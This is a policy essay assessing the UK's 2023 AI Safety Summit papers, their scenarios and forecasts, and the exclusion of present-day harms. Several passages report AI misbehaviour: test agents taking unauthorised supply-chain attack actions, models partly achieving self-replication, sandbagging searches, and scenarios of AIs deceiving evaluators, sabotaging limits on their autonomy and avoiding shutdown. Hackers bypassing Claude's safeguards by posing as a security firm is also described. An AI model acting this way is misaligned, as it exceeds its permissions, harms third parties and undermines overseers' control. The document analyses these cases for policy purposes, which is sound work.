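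DSIT called the danger "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It reported that many experts thought such an outcome very unlikely, that some thought the subject distracted from present harms, and that others doubted whether anyone could assess such hypothetical scenarios. On the other side, it cited the warnings of Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, and the May 2023 statement on extinction, whose signatories included more than 100 professors.

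In the footnotes, though, DSIT cited only one article, co-written by the linguist Emily Bender, for both the claim about distraction and the doubts about hypothetical scenarios. It cited several technical papers and a well-known book in support of the case for concern. This imbalance was not dishonest, because DSIT had announced that it would concentrate on evidence for risks. However, a minister who read the paper would have learned that many experts were unconcerned but very little about why.

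### Replication, disobedience and dependence

Autonomous replication is the easiest of these capabilities to check, because AISI has built tests for it. The tests include simplified versions of the necessary steps, such as buying computing power and passing banks' identity checks. In early 2023 the best model succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tests AISI reported. By summer 2025 two models had passed 60%.

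That is a large change in two years, but models did better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computers, than at copying themselves onto a computer and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to manage the whole process in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to. DSIT's statement that no system had this capability therefore still looked right in 2025, although models had come much closer to it.

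The evidence on disposition has changed more recently. In 2025 AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for models deliberately underperforming to hide their abilities. It found none, although models could do this when told to, and AISI warned that its methods might have missed cases. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (February 2026), Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The article mentions early signs of deception and cheating.

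Later that year AISI had a serious incident of its own when AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI treated the incident as an alignment failure and investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

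These incidents support the first step of DSIT's argument and are much more serious than the example of the misplaced claw. They are weaker evidence for the last step, because an agent that breaks the rules during a hacking test may be pursuing the task too aggressively, without any general tendency to seek influence or resist correction. DSIT had also reported the view that AI systems were unlikely ever to develop the skills needed to reduce human control, but the incidents make that view untenable, at least for hacking.

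There is also evidence for DSIT's other route. AISI examined more than 1,000 software tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions such as trades and transfers, rather than only read and analyse data. AISI counted only publicly listed tools and did not check whether they worked as claimed. But people had begun to voluntarily give agents access to financial systems, which were one of DSIT's two examples of what an AI system would need to control before it could cause a catastrophe.

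## The annexes on AI scenarios to 2030 and security risks to 2025

The British government published two supporting papers alongside its main discussion paper. Annex A sets out five ways AI might develop by 2030. Annex B assesses the dangers of generative AI, which creates text, images and other content, up to 2025. The next day, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) told an audience at the Royal Society that the papers provided "a stark warning".

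The scenarios in Annex A are stories about what could happen, and officials never estimated how likely any of them was. Annex B, by contrast, contains forecasts with dates and, in many cases, odds, so readers can now compare them with events.

### How GO-Science built the scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the Prime Minister and cabinet, wrote Annex A. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* dates the research to between April and September 2023. That puts its start about two months before Sunak announced the summit, so GO-Science can't have begun the work to justify the summit's agenda.

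More than 50 experts contributed. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Others included Geoffrey Hinton, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and Jack Stilgoe, one of the summit's critics.

GO-Science first looked for factors that were both very important to the future of AI and very hard to predict. It chose five of these "critical uncertainties":

- how capable AI becomes
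- who owns it and who has access to it
- how safe it is
- how widely people use it
- how well countries cooperate

According to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a later revision, the team then defined two plausible extremes for each of the five uncertainties, which gave 32 possible combinations. They removed combinations that made little sense, such as those in which one outcome would rule out another. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

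GO-Science assumed no new action by the British government, so that officials could test their policies against each scenario. It also deliberately left out largely benign futures, so the number of bad outcomes in the set is not evidence that bad outcomes are likely.

### Five versions of 2030

- **Unpredictable advanced AI.** In the late 2020s, open-source developers combine AI systems into agents that can plan and carry out complex tasks. The agents sometimes hijack data and computing power to reach their goals. Some users cause accidents and others attack infrastructure, and in 2030 intelligence services start to notice terrorists using the tools to try to make bioweapons.
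- **AI disrupts the workforce.** A few technology giants control fairly narrow systems that mostly do what their operators expect. Businesses use them to cut costs, unemployment and poverty rise, and there is a public backlash.
- **AI "Wild West".** Many companies and countries, including authoritarian states, offer moderately capable systems. Criminals use them for scams, while states and others clone voices and faces for espionage and political interference. The authorities struggle to keep up.
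- **Advanced AI on a knife edge.** A large company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most mental tasks. The system passes the agreed checks, but evaluators can't tell whether it is hiding something because it recognises that they are testing it.
- **AI disappoints.** Progress is slow, investors move on to fusion and quantum computing, and most people feel indifferent. Some people still misuse AI, and inaccurate systems still lead to bad decisions.

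Every scenario except the one about the workforce includes misuse, which supports the government's decision to put misuse on the agenda. But much of this misuse is fraud, voice cloning and political interference, and some of it comes from states. The summit concentrated on more destructive attacks by non-state actors.

Loss of control is central to only one scenario, the knife edge, and even there GO-Science left open whether anything had gone wrong. It also plays a part in the scenario about unpredictable agents, which cause damage their users did not intend.

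The workforce scenario fits the summit's agenda least well. When GO-Science later scored the scenarios from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, it gave this one the top mark for safety. In it, the systems work and nobody loses control of them, but many people still end up poorer. Completely solving misuse and loss of control, the two risks the summit chose, would not have prevented this.

GO-Science also sorted future risks into eight categories, of which three fit the summit's agenda: new capabilities for malicious people, loss of human control, and reliance on AI that people cannot later undo. The other five were:

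- well-meaning people applying AI to the wrong task
- poor performance, such as biased decisions
- unexpected interactions between AI systems
- effects on society, politics and the economy
- public concern that stops people from getting the benefits

GO-Science warned that focusing on unpredictable future risks while neglecting clear near-term ones would be "inefficient". It reasoned that future risks would include worse versions of today's risks, so governments could learn by dealing with today's first. This is convincing for fraud and bias, which governments could already study, but less so for AI that evades its operators, because there were few real cases in 2023.

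### How confident GO-Science was about existential risk

GO-Science defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. It concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned or inadequately controlled. The Journal put the first part of this conclusion in its headline, *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023). GO-Science also reported that many experts thought the risk very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen.

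GO-Science described the two routes to disaster in DSIT's main paper, people's gradual dependence on AI and a system that resists correction, and added a third. In the third, one company might get so far ahead that its model controls or underlies many important systems, which then fail in unexpected ways. This risk comes partly from competition between companies, which was not on the summit's list of risks.

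Experts broadly agreed on which characteristics of an AI system would be most dangerous, including self-improvement, the ability to avoid shutdown, and awareness of whether it is in training or in real use. They disagreed about almost everything else, including when AGI would arrive (estimates ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never) and whether developers could build a reliable off-switch. GO-Science noted that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it.

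"Insufficient evidence to rule out" is a weak claim, since it could describe a 1% chance or a 40% chance. GO-Science used standard probability terms elsewhere in the paper, such as "almost certain" for its prediction that open-source models would improve, but it did not apply any of them to existential risk.

Sunak represented this fairly well in his speech. He said that humanity might lose control of AI "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", that some experts thought it would never happen, and that people did not need to lose sleep over it. But Rachel Coldicutt, an expert on the social impact of technology, said in the BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns* that the government's papers moderated some of the fervour about futuristic threats, and she pointed to a gap between the political position and the technical one.

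Annex A is more cautious than the summit's agenda. That doesn't make the agenda wrong, because governments often prepare for unlikely disasters. But it means the case for discussing loss of control depended on how bad the outcome would be, not on evidence that it was likely.

### The security assessment

Annex B, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, is much shorter than Annex A. It lists its sources as research, expert opinion, public information and intelligence assessments. Annex A has nearly 190 footnotes, but officials gave no references in Annex B and did not say which judgements came from intelligence, so readers had to take much of it on trust.

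Officials expressed many of their judgements in the terms of a "probability yardstick" used in intelligence assessments:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The central judgement of "Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025" was that, by 2025, generative AI would be more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, but would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. The paper divided the risks into three overlapping areas.

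The annex on security risks to 2025 rated digital risks, such as hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse images, as the most likely and the highest in impact. It said criminals would probably adopt AI about as fast as everyone else, though a few innovators would adopt it earlier. It also said AI would improve digital defences.

Officials expected political risks to become as significant as digital ones. They worried that fake content and personalised disinformation could damage trust in government and increase polarisation.

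Physical risks would probably rise as companies built generative AI into infrastructure and other physical systems. AI could also help people gather knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons. But attackers would still need components, equipment and practical skills, and officials were almost certain that physical supply chains would remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks.

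*Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* concludes that "the aggregate risk is significant". It does not define "significant", which is not a term on its probability yardstick, or explain how the risks were added together. It does say that the risks could make one another worse, which is a reason to consider them as a whole, but the conclusion is too vague to test.

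Annex B, the published intelligence work, strongly supports the summit's focus on misuse but offers almost no support for its focus on loss of control. Officials mentioned unpredictable systems and over-reliance on a few suppliers, but wrote nothing about AI escaping or resisting human control. This may be because the annex covered risks only to 2025, and few people expected AI to do either by then.

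Annex B also focuses on a different kind of misuse from the one politicians emphasised. Sunak began his list of dangers with chemical and biological weapons, whereas officials thought digital crime would do the most harm up to 2025. They expected damage to public trust and politics to become just as significant, yet the summit's focus on two risks largely left out misinformation.

### Checking the forecasts

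Officials wrote of risks "to 2025" and also of "the next 18 months", which would have ended in April 2025. Allowing them until the end of that year gives these results:

| Forecast | Stated odds | Result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers release larger and better language models | Almost certain | Correct |
| The pace of development slows | Unlikely | It did not slow |
| Open models overtake the best commercial ones | Highly unlikely | They did not, but the gap narrowed |
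| AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely | It did not, but it came close |
| Less skilled attackers carry out attacks that were once beyond them | Almost certain | Plausible, but hard to confirm |
| Physical risks rise as AI enters infrastructure | Likely | Little sign of it |
| Political risks become as significant as digital ones | None given | Not shown |

The judgement on hacking proved correct, but only narrowly. In November 2025, suspected Chinese state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code in a largely automated intrusion against around 30 organisations. The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* reports that the hackers got round Claude's safeguards by posing as a legitimate security firm, but that most of the attacks failed.

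Officials were also right about open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that these models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025. Commercial developers still had a lead, but that gap would give a government little time to prepare before dangerous capabilities spread.

The forecast about less skilled attackers is harder to judge. AISI's tests show that AI can give novices much more help than before, but not whether novices have used that help in real attacks. When GO-Science reviewed malicious use in 2026, it described two cases from the previous year: the Chinese campaign and a scheme in which North Korean operatives used AI to get jobs fraudulently at large American companies. Both involved states or people linked to them, and the summit's definition of misuse largely left out such actors.

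Officials were less accurate about how AI would spread. GO-Science was still saying that the integration of AI into critical infrastructure might increase in future, and it cited Anthropic data showing that 99% of AI use was for mental work done on computers. The physical risks may arrive later than officials expected. Political manipulation with AI was also still not widespread by early 2026.

Officials also wrote that unanticipated risks would almost certainly emerge. One may be emotional dependence on chatbots, which neither annex discussed. AISI found that over a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and GO-Science noted several high-profile cases of harm. Such dependence is usually neither misuse nor loss of control, because the user means no harm and can stop at any time.

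Overall, officials forecast the technology better than its effects on society, but they made too few clear forecasts to show whether the probabilities they gave were accurate. They called it "unlikely" that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. Something "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten, so they would not necessarily have been wrong if AI had done so.

### The full scenarios report

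In October 2023 GO-Science promised to publish a longer account of its five scenarios "shortly". That report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (GO-Science, 2025), is dated January 2024, but the government did not release it until 28 April 2025, as Annex C to the discussion paper. The scenarios are essentially the same as in the shorter account. The report adds their scores, more evidence and a small study of public opinion, and gives a higher figure for the number of experts consulted, at more than 70.

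GO-Science admitted that it had developed the scenarios quickly to feed into the summit and might have missed some evidence or perspectives. It also said the public study was smaller and faster than it would have liked. Participants in the study considered safety more important than capability, and found the risks of AI easier to imagine than the benefits. They also held the government responsible for safeguarding jobs, so their concerns were not limited to the summit's two risks.

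The report recommends three actions that would help in any of the scenarios: reducing bias, teaching people to use AI safely, and strengthening international cooperation. The summit was an attempt to strengthen cooperation. But the government had left bias largely to other forums, even though its own science office thought tackling it would probably be part of any good future.

### What changed in 2026

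GO-Science published new scenarios, developed with AISI and DSIT, on 15 June 2026. It explained that AI capabilities, investment and geopolitics had changed too much for the old ones to still apply. The research organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete about half the time, based on how long a person would need for them. By this measure, the best models went from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. GO-Science also pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly capable and much cheaper model in January 2025, and to the American government's shift from safety towards growth.

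The method stayed much the same, but GO-Science made the effect on jobs a separate, sixth uncertainty. It had been part of how widely people used AI, which mixed two questions, because a company can use AI heavily without dismissing anyone. GO-Science also changed the label "safety" to "security".

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | Slow Burn | Progress slows, but companies find new uses for the systems they have |
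| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability score falls from 3 to 1, and open models bring more benefits |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Transformation Economy | Use score rises from 3 to 5, because mass job losses would require many firms to adopt AI |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge, with parts of Unpredictable advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety score falls from 4 to 1 |
| None | Augmented Growth | The economy booms, most people stay in work and allies agree on safety standards |

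The capability scores cannot be compared across the two sets because GO-Science moved the scale upwards. A score of 1 now means systems substantially better than those of 2026. In Slow Burn, the most modest of the new scenarios, AI writes nearly all computer code by 2030. In its 2023 counterpart, AI still struggled with multi-step tasks in 2030, a level that real systems had already passed by 2026.

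GO-Science deliberately excluded favourable futures from its 2023 scenarios. It later added the Augmented Growth scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, which was a sensible correction.

Take-Off contains the clearest account of loss of control in any of these papers. In the old knife-edge scenario, evaluators only suspected the system might be deceiving them. In Take-Off, the leading AI system has acquired hidden goals during training, controls critical systems and secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. Its developers dismiss the warning signs because they are racing China. Open Frontier also includes rogue systems that gather resources and avoid shutdown, even though AI progress has slowed there.

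The wording on existential risk became stronger too. In 2023 GO-Science could not rule out an existential threat. In 2026 its main findings included that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" unless governments intervened, and that it could displace large numbers of workers by 2030, a risk that the summit had left to others. The revision shows that officials had come to take both dangers more seriously, but GO-Science again declined to estimate the likelihood of any scenario.

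## Why present-day harms were left out, and whether the reasons hold

In one paragraph of its scope document, the UK government set aside most of the harm AI was already doing. It wrote that its focus on misuse and loss of control was "not to minimise the wider societal risks" of AI, such as misinformation, bias and "the potential for mass automation". But it considered those risks "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies, and it wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative".

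The government left out mass automation, which was still mostly a prediction in 2023, and included cyber-attacks, when criminals were already using AI to help with scams and hacking. So the agenda was not simply a choice between present and future harms, though people usually describe it that way. The three excluded harms were alike in that, according to officials, somebody else was dealing with them.

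Officials said that other international forums and British regulators were already dealing with present-day harms, and that a small meeting needed a narrow subject. DSIT also told Tech Monitor that it would keep the focus on frontier models because of the severity of the risks and the pace of development. With more powerful models due within months, that was a good reason to hold a summit on frontier AI, but it doesn't show that the other harms were being dealt with adequately elsewhere.

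### The crowded international field

The government said countries were already working on the wider harms through the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Two weeks before the summit, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said in UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* that many international bodies were looking at other aspects of AI safety, and that Britain should not add to "an already crowded space".

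But at least one of these forums was also working on frontier risks. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) is dated 30 October, two days before the summit. The G7 wrote this code for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", which is close to the summit's definition of frontier AI. The excerpts in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* list risks that companies should test for, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, interference with critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves.

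The G7's work covered nearly the same risks as the Bletchley agenda, so if it was a good enough reason to leave out bias, it was also a reason to leave out bioweapons. An EU official came close to making this point in PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*. The official thought the G7 process had covered the subject well and the British conference might not have been necessary, but added, "why not?"

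The government presumably knew what the G7 was planning to include in its code, even though the code was unfinished when the scope document came out in September. Mian told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the same civil servants and ministers had worked on both the G7 process and the summit.

A better reply is that the summit added things the G7 could not. The G7 code was voluntary guidance for companies, whereas the summit led to a plan for governments to test new models themselves. The summit also included China, which is not in the G7. EU officials accepted that the summit was useful because it brought in new countries.

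However, China did not belong to any of the four bodies that the government named. If its absence was a reason to hold a new meeting about frontier AI, it was also a reason to hold one about misinformation and bias. There was probably a diplomatic reason not to. Clifford told MPs that China controls its models tightly because it does not have freedom of speech. It is hard to imagine China and the United States agreeing on what counts as misinformation. Officials had similarly found it easier to discuss terrorists than governments. But they did not give diplomatic difficulty as a reason for leaving misinformation out.

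The forums to which the government left bias did more than talk. The Council of Europe completed a treaty on AI and human rights, which Britain signed in September 2024. A human rights treaty does much less for people who lose their jobs. The existence of other forums was a fair reason not to start a rival negotiation about bias, but it does not explain why officials treated bias and bioweapons differently.

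### Regulators without new powers

The government also relied on its white paper, which left AI to existing regulators. This was a more serious answer than the one about international forums, because regulators can investigate and fine people, but how well it worked depended on the harm.

This argument was strongest for bias. Discrimination law applies to an employer or a bank whether a person or a program makes the decision. Mian told MPs that the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, had published an explanation of how the law applied to AI and had already taken at least a couple of significant enforcement actions.

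Misinformation was a harder case. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, asked which regulator would stop deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) from disrupting an election. Mian named the Electoral Commission. Clark then asked whether the commission had the powers it needed, and Mian said he did not have the answer that day. A general election was due by January 2025, and Clark pointed out that the government had just announced its last legislative programme before then. If the commission lacked a power, it would probably have to manage without it.

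The white paper contained almost nothing to address mass automation. None of its five principles is about jobs, and a regulator cannot stop a company from lawfully replacing its staff with software. The government mentioned "wider work across government" in the scope document but did not say what this work was.

Officials maintained that regulators needed no new powers, because DSIT had seen no evidence that they lacked any. Donelan told the committee that there would be no AI bill in that session, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Clark found it hard to believe that none of the many regulators needed a single change to powers that Parliament had granted before the recent advances in AI, and called this a "bizarre remarkable coincidence".

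Mian replied that the law was changing. The Online Safety Act had passed about two weeks earlier, and Parliament was considering bills on digital markets and data protection. Clark thought this proved his point, since two regulators that happened to have bills before Parliament had turned out to need new powers.

The data protection bill was also an odd example for Mian to cite as evidence of protection, because campaigners thought it would weaken that protection. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* quotes government notes describing the bill as "co-designed with industry, for industry". The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, called it the "Data Grab Bill" and expected it to leave people less able to object to how others used their data.

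Clifford's argument that regulators needed staff and skills more than new powers was a better one, but it makes money and expertise the test.

The government did not do very well on that test. In the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), a transcript of a House of Lords hearing on 28 November, Camrose described a new "central AI risk function" in DSIT. Its staff would look for risks from existing technology and advise regulators. Lizzie Greenhalgh, a DSIT official responsible for AI regulation, said that it covered all AI risks, not just those at the frontier. When a peer asked what its budget was, she did not know. Camrose had just put the AI Safety Institute's budget at about £65 million a year, or £400 million in total.

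The Lords committee heard in detail what the government was spending on frontier models but very little about its spending on everything else. An official's failure to remember a figure doesn't show how large it was. The Bishop of Leeds, a member of the committee, recalled that regulators had earlier told it both that they could deal with whatever was coming and that they had no idea what was coming.

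### The committee's 12 challenges

MPs had offered the government a broader agenda before it settled on a narrow one. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report, came out on 31 August, less than four weeks before the scope document. In it the committee set out 12 challenges and recommended that they "form the basis for discussion" at the summit. The government took up few of them:

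| Place in the scope document | The committee's challenges |
|---|---|
| Included | Existential risk |
| Purpose of the summit | International coordination |
| Left to others | Bias, misrepresentation (such as deepfakes), employment |
| Not mentioned | Privacy, access to data, access to computing power, systems that cannot explain their results, open source, copyright, liability |

Twelve subjects would have been too many for two days, and some of them, such as copyright, seem to belong in national law. Others were hard to separate from frontier AI. For example, the committee asked whether developers should have to make their code public, which affects who can misuse a powerful model. Clifford later told MPs that open source had come up in the roundtables and would be among the hardest issues for governments.

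Besides recommending an AI bill, the committee warned that the white paper's approach already risked falling behind the technology. But it wanted to keep the approach, and its final report in May 2024 endorsed regulation by sector, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. Clark wanted the government to check whether the system worked, and told PoliticsHome that ministers should publish a "gaps analysis" showing where the existing rules could not deal with AI. A government that had told the world its regulators would handle bias and misinformation should have been able to meet this modest request.

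At a Lords hearing in November, Baroness Stowell, the chair, asked Camrose whether the government had shifted its emphasis to safety after publishing the white paper. He answered, "I do acknowledge that." He thought the white paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but he defended its content.

Camrose, the minister responsible, acknowledged a shift from promoting AI to making it safe. He did not admit that ministers had dropped present-day harms in favour of future ones. But his admission does weaken the case for relying on the white paper, because officials had assigned bias, misinformation and automation to a policy whose tone, by his account, had perhaps favoured innovation over safety. He also expected that the government would "inevitably" place binding requirements on both regulators and companies at some point.

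The Labour government that took office in July 2024 gave its own response to the committee. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes a plan for Parliament to establish the AI Safety Institute, which deals with frontier AI, in law, while the regulators responsible for the other harms would get help with their existing work. An office would help them update their rules, approve products faster and work together.

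### A meeting of 100 people

The simplest argument for a narrow agenda was limited space. Camrose told UKTN that Bletchley Park was quite small, which had "forced us" to invite fewer people than the government would have liked. He thought this had brought "real focus and discipline" to the guest list and the agenda. The government promised in the scope document that other important issues would come up in its wider engagement before the summit.

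But the government chose Bletchley Park, largely for its history, and Camrose himself called the symbolism "enormously important". A limit on numbers also can't determine the subject of a meeting, since a hundred people could have spent two productive days on bias in recruitment software.

A narrow subject had advantages. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the Bletchley Declaration stretched the idea of safety to cover catastrophe, human rights and the UN's development goals. He called the result "a highly unstructured list of concerns" with little practical value until someone turned it into regulation. His complaint suggests that governments might have produced a similarly unstructured result if they had tried to negotiate about everything. Ciaran Martin, another Oxford professor, defended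 the summit by saying that the alternative was "nothing at all" rather than a better event.

That is probably too generous to the organisers, because there was at least one other way to keep the subject narrow. The government could have limited the summit to one remedy, such as testing models before release, instead of two kinds of harm. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, told Tech Monitor that testing and other practical measures could reduce future risks while "keeping people safe in the here-and-now". A summit on testing need not have been any larger, and its participants could have asked both whether a model helps people make weapons and whether it treats women worse than men.

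This would have worked better for some harms than for others. A test can show that a model gives biased answers, but whether the model puts people out of work depends mostly on what employers do with it. The AI Safety Institute showed that the idea was practical for bias, at least, when its staff demonstrated a biased model at the summit. The number of seats was a reason to choose a narrow subject, but not necessarily to choose misuse and loss of control.

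### What the critics wanted

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". The TUC (a federation of 48 British trade unions with 5.5 million members), Connected by Data (which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI) and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists signatories including Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the main American and European union confederations.

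Some of the critics had recently worked with the government. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* notes that Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of the government's AI Council, signed. So did Neil Lawrence, who had been interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation until the government quietly disbanded the board in early September. Camrose told the Lords that both bodies had reached the end of their terms and that their quarterly meetings were too slow for AI. He may have been right about the meetings, but the government let go of two groups that had advised it on AI more generally in the same year that it gathered experts on frontier AI.

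The signatories objected to the guest list and the subject. According to the full text published by the TUC, they felt that the communities and workers most affected by AI had been "marginalised", and that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They wanted attention for people fired by an algorithm, profiled by lenders based on their postcode, or living under biometric surveillance or "discredited predictive policing". They argued that tackling these problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

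Their complaint about the guest list was the stronger one. The government had invited civil society groups, as Mian pointed out, but there were few seats and it had fixed the scope before its official workshops began. Kate Bell of the TUC said that unions and wider civil society had been "denied proper representation".

The critics were less fair in describing the summit's subject as remote, existential risks. Half of its official focus was on misuse, including cyber-attacks, which were neither remote nor necessarily existential. Most of the critics' examples involved fairly narrow systems that employers, lenders and police forces use within one country. A national government can regulate these without first holding an international summit, which was roughly what ministers had said.

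Some of the letter's examples show a weakness in the government's reliance on domestic rules, because the state itself is using the AI. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said public bodies were exposing citizens to "error and bias on a massive scale". Damini Satija of Amnesty International pointed out that Sunak had promoted AI the week before as a way to catch benefit fraudsters, without mentioning research on how such systems discriminate.

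The government had a voluntary standard for public bodies to record how they used algorithms. Clark told Mian that they had published only six reports in more than a year. He contrasted this with draft American rules that would require every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days and report on uses such as facial matching, predicting reoffending and screening tenants. Mian did not accept that Britain was behind.

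Academics made a different criticism. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said in Science in Parliament that the choice of subject meant "effectively" ignoring an exceptional body of research on AI ethics and regulation. "We know the risks that AI poses now," he said, adding that researchers had developed ways to address them. He asked why governments were still so reluctant to regulate.

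Mittelstadt's argument is a good reason to pass laws but a weaker reason to change the summit. If experts already understand a harm and know how to reduce it, the next step is for a parliament to act. An international meeting is more useful for problems that nobody yet understands. But the government did not legislate on the harms it left out, which weakens its defence.

Other critics thought that talk of catastrophe was itself harmful. Lulu Shi, also at Oxford, called it "dangerous" because it led debate away from existing harms such as surveillance that punishes marginalised groups. Computer Weekly reported that Abeba Birhane, an adviser to the Mozilla Foundation, told an event the day before the summit that developers used "non-existent issues such as existential risk" to avoid responsibility for the harm they were doing. Her own audits had found that bigger training datasets contained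 more hateful content, contrary to the common assumption that good content would offset the bad.

It is difficult to show that attention to frontier risks reduced action on present-day harms. Britain passed no law on frontier AI in 2023, so frontier regulation did not displace action on present-day harms, but the focus on frontier risks may have diverted money and ministers' time from them. Russ Shaw, who leads the network London Tech Advocates, welcomed the summit's focus because he thought governments often get "caught up in the here and now" and neglect to plan ahead.

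Some of the criticism came from outside campaign groups. PoliticsHome cited a report by Global Counsel, a public affairs firm, which found that political, business and academic figures were highly critical of the focus on frontier AI over near-term risks. Clark praised the government for organising the summit, but described existential risk as "just one of the 12 governance challenges" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023). He wanted ministers to treat the others as a priority and to start by answering his committee's August report.

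The most prominent critic was a summit guest, US Vice President Kamala Harris. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she told an audience at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day that safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". She asked whether it was not existential for a family when biased facial recognition put a young father in prison.

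### The officials' defence

When Clifford and Mian appeared before MPs on 8 November, they mostly denied that the exclusion had been very strict. Clark asked whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, and Clifford said, "I think it is a safety risk." He took the same view of misinformation and interference in elections. He also pointed out that the summit had included a roundtable on AI's effects on society.

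Both men rejected the idea that the summit had put long-term risks ahead of short-term ones. Clifford said that 12 months was a long time in AI and that people should think of all these risks as short-term. Mian called some of the press coverage "slightly overdone" and said that several supposedly long-term risks might not be long-term. He used his better-known phrase, "massively oversold", to describe the supposed division between civil society groups and companies.

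They were largely right about the timing, as events showed in 2026, when AI agents attacked real companies without authorisation. The attacks weaken some critics' claim that loss of control was pure speculation, though they were not an existential catastrophe and do not show that one is coming.

However, being right about timing does not justify leaving bias out. The September argument was that bias belonged in other forums and with other regulators. If bias was a safety risk all along, as Clifford said in November, a summit on AI safety needed a stronger reason to exclude it. As evidence that the organisers had not really excluded it, Clifford cited the final programme, which they published three weeks after the scope document. The programme suggests that the original scope was too narrow, or at least that the organisers stopped believing in it.

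Mian did not use the word "safety" consistently. He told Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, that sector regulators would deal with "non-safety issues", by which he meant problems that arise when people put AI to use. A few minutes later Clark asked him whether bias in tenant screening was a safety issue, and Mian replied that safety included "issues that are presenting now". His first answer left bias to regulators and excluded it from the summit, while his second made it a summit topic, though the government had given it very little space on the agenda.

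Clifford was more candid about this than his colleague. He told MPs that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that governments still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues. He expected "fierce international debate". That seems a fair account of why the harms were difficult to include, and it would have been more convincing in September than the claim that others were already dealing with them.

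### The exclusion after 2023

France broadened the summits' narrow agenda when it hosted in Paris in 2025. India named the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit, and made safe and trusted AI one of its seven themes, alongside subjects such as skills, inclusion and economic development.

The later summits in France and India had broader agendas, as the critics had wanted, but much of what they added was about sharing the benefits of AI rather than protecting people from harms such as biased algorithms. Frontier risks also got a smaller share of the attention. This supports Camrose's worry about crowded agendas more than it supports the decision to leave out any particular harm.

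The exclusion became firmer in Britain. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a UK government press release of 14 February 2025, announced that the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle presented the change partly as economic policy, saying that it would help Britain to "unleash AI and grow the economy" (Fortune, 2025).

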